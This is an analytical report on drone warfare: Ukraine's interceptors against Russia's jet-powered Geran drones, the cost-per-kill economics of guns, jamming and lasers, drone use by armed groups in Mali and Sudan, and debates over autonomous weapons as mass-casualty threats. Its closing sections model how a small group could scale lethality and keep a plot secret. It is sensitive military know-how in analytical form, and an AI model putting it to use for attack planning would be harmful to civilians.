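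Faster drones weaken a cheap defence. If sensors detect a drone 30 kilometres away, a crew has 10 to 12 minutes before a Geran-2 arrives but only five or six before a jet-powered Geran-3 does. With half the time, an interceptor can reach targets only half as far from its crew, so covering the same area takes roughly four times as many crews. Interceptors also need to be faster to catch a jet from behind. Ukraine's acoustic sensors recognised the Geran-2 by the sound of its piston engine, so they probably needed retuning to detect the Geran-3.

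Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. It also began attacking Kyiv in nearly continuous waves throughout the day instead of only at night, as Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports. President Zelensky said that Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet-powered drones in September. The rate varied widely from day to day, and on 30 September the Ukrainian Air Force announced a record 84 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

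Ukraine's defences gradually improved. In late October the General Staff said Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4s, one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones, and 80 per cent in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of the 1,126 jets launched, or 77 per cent, according to official counts (h.ua, 2026, *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада*). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent for jets and 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shahed-type drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

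But Russia was also launching far more jets. Zelensky's September figures imply that about 700 jets a week attacked Ukraine and roughly 300 got through. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 got through in the last full week of November. Ukraine had raised its interception rate by more than 20 percentage points, but the number of jets reaching their target areas had hardly fallen. Drapatyi called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation". The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles and glide bombs caused some of them.

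All the interception rates come from Ukraine, which has reason to overstate them to reassure its citizens and to understate them to persuade allies to send more weapons. It is therefore hard to say which way the figures might be wrong. The decline that officials reported through the summer is fairly credible because it embarrassed the government. Information about the drones themselves is more reliable, because investigators can examine engines and other wreckage, and Russian media and soldiers have published technical details.

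### When is a dearer drone worth it?

An attacker gains from switching to a more expensive drone if the share that gets through rises by a larger factor than the price. The table below uses assumed prices of $35,000 for an ordinary Geran and four times that, $140,000, for a jet-powered one. The second price is a guess, because Meduza reports only that the jet costs "several times" as much.

| Drone | Period | Share stopped | Russia's cost per drone that gets through |
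|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | September | 55% | $311,000 |
| Jet | 22–28 November | 77% | $619,000 |
| Jet | Early December | 80% | $700,000 |
| Ordinary, with decoys | 22–28 November | 91% | $389,000 |
| Ordinary | Early December | 95% | $700,000 |

If Ukraine was already stopping 95 per cent of ordinary Gerans in September, each success with a jet cost less than half as much as one with an ordinary drone. At Drapatyi's December rates, the jet has lost that advantage. On the November figures, the ordinary drone is already the better buy, but that row is the least reliable because it includes decoys, which cost less than Gerans and which defenders may sensibly ignore.

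Another reason Russia may still prefer jet drones is what Ukraine has to spend to stop them. F-16s account for 40 per cent of the jets shot down, according to Drapatyi, who also said that air-to-air missiles for F-16s and MiGs are in short supply. At that rate, F-16s would have destroyed about 350 jets in the last full week of November. If each kill took one $500,000 missile, the price RUSI gives for those that American F-15s fired at drones, Ukraine would have spent about $174 million. All 1,126 jets would have cost Russia about $158 million. Pilots also use cannon, so Ukraine probably spent less. With guided rockets at $35,000 each, the same kills would have cost about $12 million.

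Stopping one jet costs anywhere from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to a charity founded by the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko and cited in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). The charity argues that only cheap interceptor drones can keep the defence affordable. The prices support this, since a $2,000 interceptor costs a seventieth of the assumed price of a jet. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) similarly argues that Russia's strategy threatens the cheap defences that let Ukraine save its missiles for other targets, even though those missiles can still stop the jets.

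A cheap defence can succeed and still leave the defender under heavy attack. Ukraine's interceptors removed the Geran's main attraction, its low price, by pushing Russia to use a jet-powered weapon that Meduza says is a small cruise missile. Russia can now buy fewer weapons for the same money, but for several months far more of them got through. If Ukraine mass-produces an interceptor that reliably catches jets, Russia will have to pay for an even better weapon or go back to launching slow drones in enormous numbers.

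For now, Russia seems to be paying for jet drones. Zelensky said that Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If Russia spent it all on jet drones at $140,000 each, it could buy about 235 a day, compared with about 160 a day in late November.

The side that adapts faster does better in such a contest, and warning alone is not enough. Ukraine had more than a year between Russia's first jet-powered drone and the mass attacks of summer 2026, but Harasym and colleagues say its leaders failed to prepare. Ukraine had to finish developing new interceptors, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to use them while the jet drones were arriving.

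The United States was slower still, despite having much more money. It began testing experimental interceptor drones in Syria in 2018. In December 2023 it announced plans for nearly 7,000 Coyotes by 2029, and the next year it confirmed an order for 600. Its vehicle-mounted short-range defence programme started with $1.2 billion for 144 systems and took about six years to go from prototype to large-scale procurement. When the Iran war began, American forces turned to Ukraine for help, and they are now using a cheap interceptor drone called Merops. Working counter-drone weapons already existed, but the United States had not deployed enough of them where its soldiers were.

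### Guns, jamming and lasers in combat

Guns have worked well at short range. RUSI describes the German Gepard, an armoured vehicle with its own radar and autocannon, as highly effective in Ukraine, though Ukraine had too few of them and too little ammunition. In March 2026 a C-RAM gun shot down two loitering munitions attacking the American embassy in Baghdad, according to another RUSI commentary. A week later an Iranian proxy struck targets inside Camp Victory, an American base in the city. Drones can fly above a gun's reach, and each gun protects only what is close to it, so a country would need a great many to protect all its power stations and refineries.

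Guns also cost more per kill than the price of a shell suggests. In the Iran war, the coalition paid $25 million for about 509,500 rounds, or around $49 each. Its guns would have had to destroy more than 700 drones in 16 days to bring the cost per kill below $35,000. Nobody has published how many they destroyed. If it was only 100, each kill cost $250,000, twice the price of a Coyote but still far below that of a Patriot.

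Even gun ammunition could run short in a long war. The commentary that gives the $25 million figure estimates that replacing the rounds will take almost 4,000 kilograms of tungsten, and China controls over 80 per cent of world production. The propellant and explosives come from the same few American factories that supply the missile programmes.

Aircraft guns are riskier for the people firing them. During Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025, some American jets ran out of missiles, and their pilots flew dangerous low-level passes to fire cannon at drones.

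It is harder to tell how much jamming achieves, because Ukraine's totals usually count shot-down and jammed drones together. The record 84 per cent on 30 September includes both. A jammed drone may crash in a field, but it may also hit a house. Jamming costs almost nothing per drone once a country has the transmitters, but it stops working when the attacker fits better antennas or navigation that needs no satellite signal.

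Lasers have the weakest combat record of the three. Developers promise shots that cost pennies, and the United States has spent billions on the technology. Around 2023 it sent 50-kilowatt lasers on armoured vehicles to Iraq, where dust reportedly caused maintenance and reliability problems and the results were unsatisfactory. A pallet-mounted laser reportedly did better, but American forces have not adopted it at scale. In November 2026 Ukraine showed a laser among six ways of bringing down jet drones. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third of the jets got through in October, and that a presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss mass production. One successful shot shows that a laser can destroy a jet drone, but is little evidence of how many it could stop in a night of mass attacks or in bad weather.

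### What autonomy gives each side

Software has so far helped defenders more than attackers in long-range drone warfare. Automated final guidance turned a hobby-sized quadcopter into an effective interceptor that people could learn to use quickly, while Russia's largest recent gain came from a jet engine rather than software. Software may have helped defenders more because their task is easier. An interceptor has to recognise a drone against the sky, usually far from any person, while an attacking drone that chose its own targets would have to pick out vehicles or buildings among things it should not hit.

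Faster attackers also make autonomy more valuable to the defender. With five minutes of warning and dozens of jet drones arriving together, a crew has little time to assign an interceptor to each one. Software could do this much faster, and could also launch the interceptors and let them choose among the incoming drones. Interceptors that choose their own targets would be autonomous weapons, like the automatic guns on warships. They would probably raise fewer legal objections than a weapon that hunts people, because their usual targets are uncrewed.

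The greater danger is shooting down the wrong aircraft. In the first 100 hours of the Iran war, the United States lost three F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait. Replacing them will cost about $309 million, most of the $359 million that CSIS estimated for all American equipment losses and infrastructure damage in that period. Ukraine's F-16s and interceptor drones chase the same jets, so an interceptor that chose its own target would need a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft. Restricting interceptors to areas closed to crewed aircraft would be safer but would leave gaps in coverage.

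Attackers have needed less autonomy because many of the most valuable targets don't move. CSIS notes that Iran had decades to list the buildings it wanted to hit. Iran may have needed Russian or Chinese intelligence to find mobile targets, and a drone that could search on its own would help most with those.

A Geran-3 that Ukraine recovered undamaged in September 2025 carried a camera with a live link, which could let an operator in Russia adjust its course or choose another target. Defenders can jam that link, but onboard software that recognised targets would remove this weakness. The software might need the $800 of extra sensors discussed earlier, which would add only 0.6 per cent to the price of a $140,000 jet-powered drone, compared with about 2 per cent for an ordinary Geran. Cheap defences that push attackers towards more expensive drones therefore also make autonomy relatively cheaper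 to add.

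## Who can field cheap autonomous weapons?

At least 54 states own large armed drones, and hundreds of armed groups have attacked with small ones. Far fewer states and groups could attack every day for months, because that takes factories, trained crews and a steady supply of targets. People aimed nearly all of these drones, so they provide only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Autonomy would probably help most in armies that have more drones than pilots, such as Ukraine's, and would help less among insurgents who can get only a few dozen drones a month.

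### Money and organisational change

Adoption-capacity theory, from Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of weapons by how much money adopters need to buy or build them and how much adopters must change the way they recruit, train and fight. A weapon that requires little money or change should spread fast. An expensive weapon that fits easily into an existing force should spread first to rich states, while a cheap but disruptive one should favour organisations that change easily, rich or poor. Those that cannot adopt a weapon may look for an alternative, such as an alliance.

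Suicide bombing costs little money but disrupts the groups that adopt it. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure how rigid it was, and so how likely it was to resist the new method. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object that size would be a better measure. Measuring adaptability is also difficult with drones. If the only evidence that a group can adapt is that it has adopted drones, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Age seems to have been little obstacle in Colombia. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that almost all the major armed groups there, some with roots in the 1960s, were probably using armed drones by 2025.

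A few FPV drones cost little and need only a pilot or two. A TB2 costs millions of dollars and needs a base, trained pilots and people to interpret its video. Niger received six TB2s in May 2022 before it had any of these ready. The theory therefore predicts that FPV drones will reach almost anyone with a reason to fight and that TB2s will mostly be limited to states and groups with rich sponsors, which is roughly what has happened.

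However, how much an armed force must reorganise to use drones depends on how many it uses. A handful of insurgents can use the same drone as an army, but an army that wants to use 200,000 a month may have to reorganise. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, describes how Ukraine created new military specialities for drone operators, added drone companies to its brigades and set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems.

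### The case that drones would spread slowly

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, challenged the common view that drones would spread quickly. They argued that designing and making an advanced drone takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily get from other industries, and that using it in war also takes organisation and infrastructure. They tested this argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft.

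Gilli and Gilli concluded in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that drone strikes "would still not proliferate". Their summary in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), pointed out that France had tried for almost 15 years to imitate American and Israeli drones before giving up and buying the American Reaper. They wrote that Turkey had not managed to build an equivalent of the 20-year-old Predator, and that Iran had a long history of producing fake weapons. They also thought armed groups would find mortars and car bombs "much more cost effective" than drones.

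Turkey soon proved them wrong. Its army received its first six TB2s in March 2016, two months before the summary appeared, and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) says that 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, and covers large reusable drones such as the TB2 and the Reaper.) Iran later supplied Russia with the Shahed.

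Gilli and Gilli described real barriers, but these applied mainly to making drones. Countries that buy drones don't need laboratories to develop them, and some can also use outside crews to fly them. Drone Wars UK thinks that contractors probably operate the Chinese and Turkish drones at an airbase in eastern Libya, and that Turkish forces may fly the drones in Somalia. Other owners seem to get little use from theirs. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought drones for prestige, and by 2019 Iraq reportedly had only one working Chinese CH-4.

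Gilli and Gilli could fairly reply that their main concern was the global distribution of military power, which few of these purchases changed. Their forecast about armed groups is harder to defend. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* recounts that Islamic State and al-Qaeda were already turning commercial drones into weapons in the mid-2010s. Hundreds of other groups have since done the same.

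### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue that since the 1960s, sensors and guided missiles have made air warfare so lethal that each side survives by hiding while it tries to find the other. Drones face the same conditions, because they have to get past radar, jamming and missiles, and someone has to find their targets. Calcara and colleagues therefore expected that drones would not favour attackers, make weak states equal to strong ones, or replace close combat.

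Azerbaijan had other advantages besides drones when it defeated Armenia in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, although many commentators credited drones with the victory. It was already the stronger side, and Turkey sent it skilled troops and electronic warfare units as well as drones. Azerbaijan used decoys to expose Armenian air defences and special forces to mark targets. In the most important battle, fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian vehicles, so about 400 Azerbaijani soldiers, who had marched for five days to the city of Shusha, fought through the streets with rocket-propelled grenades.

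The war in Ukraine has supported two of the three expectations. Attackers have not gained an advantage. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes a front where massing troops for a breakthrough has become almost impossible. Soldiers also still fight at close range because drones can stop an army from using ground but cannot hold it, as an essay from the Hoover Institution notes. However, Calcara and colleagues expected drones not to help attackers because defences could stop the drones, whereas in Ukraine enough small drones get through to stop the attackers.

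The expectation about weak and strong states has fared worse. Molloy reports that small drones inflict about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, and Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army. Calcara and colleagues had written that drones alone could not overcome conventional inferiority. That remains true as worded, since Ukraine also had artillery, air defences and a great deal of foreign help, but drones narrowed the gap far more than the article suggested they would.

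The article covered only large drones, and its argument about them has held up well. Ukraine's TB2s struck many Russian columns in the first months of the invasion, then almost disappeared after August 2022. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States has lost more than 70 Predators and Reapers, worth over $1 billion, to the Houthis and Iran. Small drones are vulnerable too, but their owners can afford to lose them when each one costs $500.

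*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that this low price has changed warfare. An army has to concentrate its troops to take ground, but cheap sensors and drones make concentrated troops easy to find and kill. Davis calculates that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeds, that is 13 successes. The comparison leaves out the pilots, who are a large part of the real cost.

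Davis agrees with Calcara's group that troops have to hide to survive, but they disagree about whether cheap drones change who can win the contest between hiding and finding. Ukraine's experience supports Davis's view, at least for a country that can make drones by the million.

### How many states and groups have drones

The most useful count of armed groups comes from ACLED, which records violent events worldwide. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) covers insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* and the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) give figures for other periods. None of the totals below separates autonomous weapons from drones that a person aims.

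| What the figure counts | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| States that own large armed drones | Drone Wars UK | 54 in November 2026 |
| States that used drones | Vision of Humanity | 16 in 2018, 40 in 2023 |
| Non-state groups that attacked with drones | Vision of Humanity | 6 in 2018, 91 in 2023 |
| Non-state groups with at least one drone attack in the past five years | ACLED | 469 in December 2025 |
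| Armed groups with at least one drone attack from 2018 to 2025 | Institute for Economics & Peace | 565 |

States are acquiring large drones faster than before. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) found that 22 states obtained them in the nine years to 2021, or two to three a year. Since then, Turkey alone has supplied about four new owners a year. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) lists small and poor states among the new owners, including Albania, Kenya, Rwanda and the Maldives. African governments have signed at least 15 agreements a year to buy military drones since 2020, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025).

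Molloy gives a much higher figure, 118 states with armed drones, up from just over 40 in 2024. The increase probably reflects a broader definition rather than more than 70 states acquiring armed drones in two years. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another Hoover Institution essay, which says that more than 90 countries operate drones of any kind and that just over half of those are developing or buying armed ones.

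Armed groups took up drones faster than states did, but the spread to new groups may be slowing. Of the 469 groups that ACLED has recorded attacking with drones, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The other 411 started earlier, or up to about 100 a year over the previous four years. Groups that already have drones are using them more. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Across Latin America, it has recorded roughly 670 armed-drone events since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*.

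These totals probably undercount attacks and overstate how widespread regular use is among groups. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 attacks in 2025, more than twice ACLED's number. A group that has attacked once counts the same as one that attacks every week. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.

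### Mali: drones from the civilian market

Two armed groups in Mali, the separatist Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) and the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, have used FPV drones against the army and its Russian paramilitary allies. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos the groups filmed during a joint assault, including one of a drone diving at a Russian military vehicle and another of a strike on an airfield that narrowly misses a jet and hits three men, reportedly Russians. On 25 April 2026 the FLA said it had retaken the northern city of Kidal.

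The groups bought their drones on the civilian market. Their own work was probably limited to converting these into weapons, a practice ACLED describes as common among armed groups. Whether anyone helped them is disputed. Mali broke off relations with Ukraine in August 2024, accusing it of supporting the separatists, which Ukraine denied.

Insurgent groups in Africa do not attack with drones very often. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in three years, or about three a month. According to ADF Magazine, analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in all of Africa in 2025, almost triple the 2024 total, and JNIM and the FLA carried out more than half of them.

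Mali's army had much better drones than the armed groups. It had acquired TB2s by December 2022 and at least two of the larger Akincis by November 2024, and it carried out strikes around Kidal in 2023 that killed at least 12 civilians. The government still lost Kidal. It is impossible to measure how much the groups' drones contributed to their success, because they also had fighters on the ground. Still, the case is consistent with *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026), which argues that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage. Many of these groups previously had no way to attack from the air, while African governments already had aircraft.

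Armed groups elsewhere in Africa started with reconnaissance. Lawfare reports that Islamic State's branch in Mozambique used drones to pick out targets before its fighters attacked the towns of Mocimboa da Praia in 2020 and Palma in 2021. A group that scouts with drones already has some of the pilots and habits it needs to attack with them. Non-state groups have used drones in at least nine African countries, by Lawfare's count.

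### Sudan: drones from a sponsor

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, received far more powerful drones. Bateman and Feldstein say the United Arab Emirates (UAE) supplied the group with Chinese Wing Loong IIs, large reusable aircraft in the same class as the Reaper. The UAE denies arming the RSF. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's finding that the RSF's supply runs through networks linked to the UAE, while the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt.

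These drones gave the RSF a reach it could hardly have bought or built for itself. It used them to strike Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from any territory it held. Sustained drone strikes also helped it capture El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025. Earlier that year, many observers had credited the army's foreign drones with helping it retake the capital, Khartoum.

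Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including combatants and civilians. Drone attacks rose by 81 per cent that year while deaths rose sevenfold, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as in 2024. Heavier weapons or attacks on more crowded places could explain the change.

The RSF's long-range campaign depends on a government that could stop supplying it, whereas the groups in Mali could probably find another seller. A group can also move from receiving help to giving it. The Houthis built their drone force with Iranian designs, and ADF Magazine reports that they are now working with al-Shabaab and Islamic State in Somalia on drones.

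### What autonomy replaces

Most drones still need one pilot each. Bateman and Feldstein cite an estimate that about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones used in an earlier year of the war in Ukraine, or 0.4 per cent, were AI-enabled. The share has risen since. Feldstein puts the price of target-locking software at $100 to $400, somewhat more than the cheapest Ukrainian module costs.

In Horowitz's terms, such software slightly raises a drone's financial cost but lowers its organisational cost, because less skilled pilots can hit their targets even if jamming cuts the link near the end of the flight. Software that let one person supervise many drones, or weapons that chose their own targets, would save more labour.

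How much this helps depends on what a force is short of. Each attack in the example below uses one drone, and the smallest of the three monthly limits is the number of attacks possible that month. Ukraine used close to 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. The other figures are invented.

| Per month | Small armed group | Large army |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks its pilots could fly | 300 | 100,000 |
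| Armed drones it can obtain | 50 | 200,000 |
| Targets it can locate | 30 | 150,000 |
| **Attacks with a pilot for each drone** | **30** | **100,000** |
| **Attacks if pilots are no longer a limit** | **30** | **150,000** |
| **Attacks if drones also find their own targets** | **50** | **200,000** |

Replacing pilots lets the army attack 50 per cent more often but does not increase the number of attacks by the armed group, which already has more pilots than it needs. JNIM's recorded incidents, about three a month, suggest that it is in a similar position. The armed group could still gain from better accuracy. If guidance raised its hit rate from 20 to 40 per cent, its 30 attacks would produce 12 hits instead of six.

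Drones that searched for their own targets would help both, though less than the last row implies. Someone would still need to know roughly where to send them, and the software would have to distinguish an army truck from a trader's. A group that did not care whom it hit could use cruder software than an army that follows the laws of war.

Some forces appear to have gone this far. IT Brief UK, reporting on the Global Peace Index, says that autonomous systems in Ukraine are engaging targets without an operator in the loop, and Small Wars Journal reported in June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers. Neither report suggests that such weapons are common.

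Autonomy also does not provide explosives or factories. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to Molloy. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones. Feldstein attributes this growth partly to Ukraine's strong existing industrial base. Ukrainian manufacturers also relied on imported parts, many of them Chinese, which governments might try to control. An insurgent group may be able to copy Ukraine's software, but it cannot match Ukraine's manufacturing capacity.

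### One attack or a long campaign

A single attack can do enormous damage for its price. The Hoover essay on holding territory cites Operation Spiderweb in 2025, in which cheap Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian strategic bombers. Iranian drones also damaged a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar. Attacks like these need good intelligence, a valuable and exposed target, and surprise, but not a large stock of drones, so small groups can hope to carry out something similar. The defender can then move or shelter its remaining aircraft, which makes the next attack harder.

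A drone campaign has to stay effective after the defender adapts. One of Molloy's interviewees says that the hardware, software and radio frequencies of FPV drones all changed a great deal within a year. A sustained campaign is also expensive. At $450 each, 200,000 drones a month would cost $90 million, or more than $1 billion a year, before paying for pilots, scouts and explosives. Few armed groups could afford a tenth of that yearly cost without a sponsor.

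Many groups do not need a campaign on that scale. A few dozen drones a month can make roads and bases dangerous for an army with little protection against them, and a group with enough fighters can exploit this to take ground, as in Mali. The army's obvious response is to buy jammers. Cheap terminal guidance would then help the group continue its drone attacks.

Guidance software needs updating too, because defenders learn to hide or disguise their vehicles. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer who describes millions of hours of combat video as "food for the AI". Ukraine's army collects this video as it fights. A group that flies a few attacks a month collects very little, so if it bought or copied its software, it would depend on someone else for updates.

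## Could a small group kill large numbers of people with them?

A small group probably couldn't kill large numbers of people with autonomous weapons in the near future, unless a state mass-produces small ones built to kill people and then loses control of some of them. Small groups seem to have used at most dozens of drones in a single attack, while Russia and Iran have launched thousands in a week. With autonomous weapons, a small group would no longer be limited by how many people it has to aim them, but it would still have to pay for the weapons, obtain them and keep its plans secret.

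### The scalability argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known proponent of the view that cheap autonomous weapons could kill on a massive scale. A group of 50 people with 10,000 rifles can fire only about 50 at once, but it could in principle launch 10,000 autonomous weapons together if they need no supervision. Russell (2022) concludes that autonomous weapons will end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compares such weapons to Google, which answers billions of queries by adding computers, not staff.

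Russell made this argument to a wide audience in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at the CCW talks in November 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, paid for it. In the film, an arms manufacturer boasts that $25 million of tiny drones can wipe out half a city, and unidentified attackers then use the drones to commit massacres. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, later joined Russell in defending the film against critics.

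The argument needs five premises:

1. Software can find and attack people without supervision.
2. The weapons cost so little that a small group can afford thousands.
3. Someone makes them in large numbers, and the group can get hold of them.
4. A few people can prepare and launch them all.
5. Enough of them get past any defences.

Suppose a group has *P* people and a budget of *B*. Each weapon costs *c* and needs *h* people, and a share *s* of launched weapons kill one person each. The group can launch *B*/*c* or *P*/*h* weapons, whichever is smaller, and expected deaths are *s* times that number. Autonomy reduces *h*, and once *h* is low enough, only money limits the number of weapons, as Russell concludes.

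However, the number of attackers has never strictly limited the number of deaths. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, or more than 150 each. To increase the number of people a small group could kill, autonomous weapons would have to be more effective than the bombs and other means that terrorists already have, as well as rifles.

Russell defends the first premise by pointing out that a weapon can be much less reliable than a self-driving car. One that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, which could also send three instead of one. If the three failed independently, at least one would work 99.2 per cent of the time. But copies of the same program tend to fail for the same reasons, so conditions that cause one weapon to fail may cause the others to fail too. In a swarm, an error in one drone could also spread to the others.

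Armies still use human pilots for most small attack drones, but this is only weak evidence against the first premise. It might suggest that the software isn't ready, but Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, points out that armies need software that can tell friend from enemy and see through camouflage, while an attacker who doesn't care who dies needs much less. The other four premises are more doubtful.

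### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, argues that some drone swarms already belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn defines a swarm as a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another, and uses "drones en masse" for groups that people coordinate. The argument covers only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves.

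The US government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, identifies three reasons people treat such weapons as special.

Kallenborn uses three criteria to judge whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. The first is the amount of harm. A swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties, although Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. The second is an inability to spare civilians. People could not supervise every drone in a huge swarm, and software could not reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. The third is an unusual way of causing harm, such as disease or radiation. Swarms do not meet this criterion because they carry ordinary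 weapons, but Kallenborn considers the other two sufficient.

The point about harm is too broad on its own, since 10,000 crewed bombers would pass the same threshold. The swarm differs because it needs fewer people, so Kallenborn's case depends on the same premises as Russell's. The point about civilians may also stop holding as software improves, and Kallenborn limits it to "the near term".

Russell and Kallenborn seem to disagree about how selective the weapons would be. Russell fears that attackers could program a swarm to kill the members of one ethnic group, while Kallenborn says that swarms could not tell whom they may lawfully kill. Both could be right, because software might sort people by appearance long before it could judge whether someone is a combatant. Even sorting by appearance would produce many errors.

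Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction might make governments readier to intervene against anyone who used them. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent said they would support it if Syria used chemical weapons against its people. According to War on the Rocks, critics of the term complain that it made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. It could do the same for drones. Kallenborn told Russell that a million drones might match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not the largest nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons should remain the higher priority.

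### Scharre's objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, calls the film *Slaughterbots* good propaganda and "very much science fiction" in the opening of his response, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Longer extracts in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) show that he agrees the technology exists but rejects four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

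The assumption about mass production looks more plausible now than it did in 2017. Ukraine is on course to build 6 to 7 million FPV drones this year, and *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports President Putin's statement that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. But people fly most of these drones, and armies buy them to fight other armies. Russell said in 2021 that three good graduate students could build a single autonomous weapon as a term project, but he thought a swarm of thousands would take a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, with the best scientists and up to two years. A small group cannot run such a project, so in Russell's account the danger from small groups comes mainly from weapons that states or companies have already developed.

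Russell expects those weapons to end up in private hands, as 75 million Kalashnikov rifles have. Companies also sell autonomous weapons openly, whereas no company sells nerve gas. Scharre concedes part of this, writing that the technology to turn hobby drones into "crude autonomous weapons" is already too common to stop. Kallenborn expects simple quadcopters to spread widely but swarms of large, sophisticated machines to stay with the stronger states.

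A Kalashnikov works for decades, but a military drone can be out of date within months because defenders adapt. An old drone might still work against civilians with no defences, so leaked weapons would be a bigger problem for cities than for armies.

Scharre points out that governments are developing many ways to stop small drones, and that even chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell agrees that countermeasures will appear but doubts that any would stop millions of drones. Choussat adds that defences have to be in place beforehand and cannot cover a whole city. That is probably true, since some drones in the wars in Ukraine and Iran get through even where the defender is well prepared. But defences do not have to stop every drone to prevent deaths on the scale shown in the film.

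A large plot is also hard to hide. The winners of the Pentagon's first drone competition delivered 13,440 drones in just over five months, with government contracts and no need for secrecy. A group seeking tens of thousands would have to buy on the scale of an army. Each extra member also adds risk. If every member independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a group of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden, and a group of ten has an 82 per cent chance. On these assumptions, autonomy would reduce the number of accomplices plotters need, which would help them keep their secret as well as launch more weapons.

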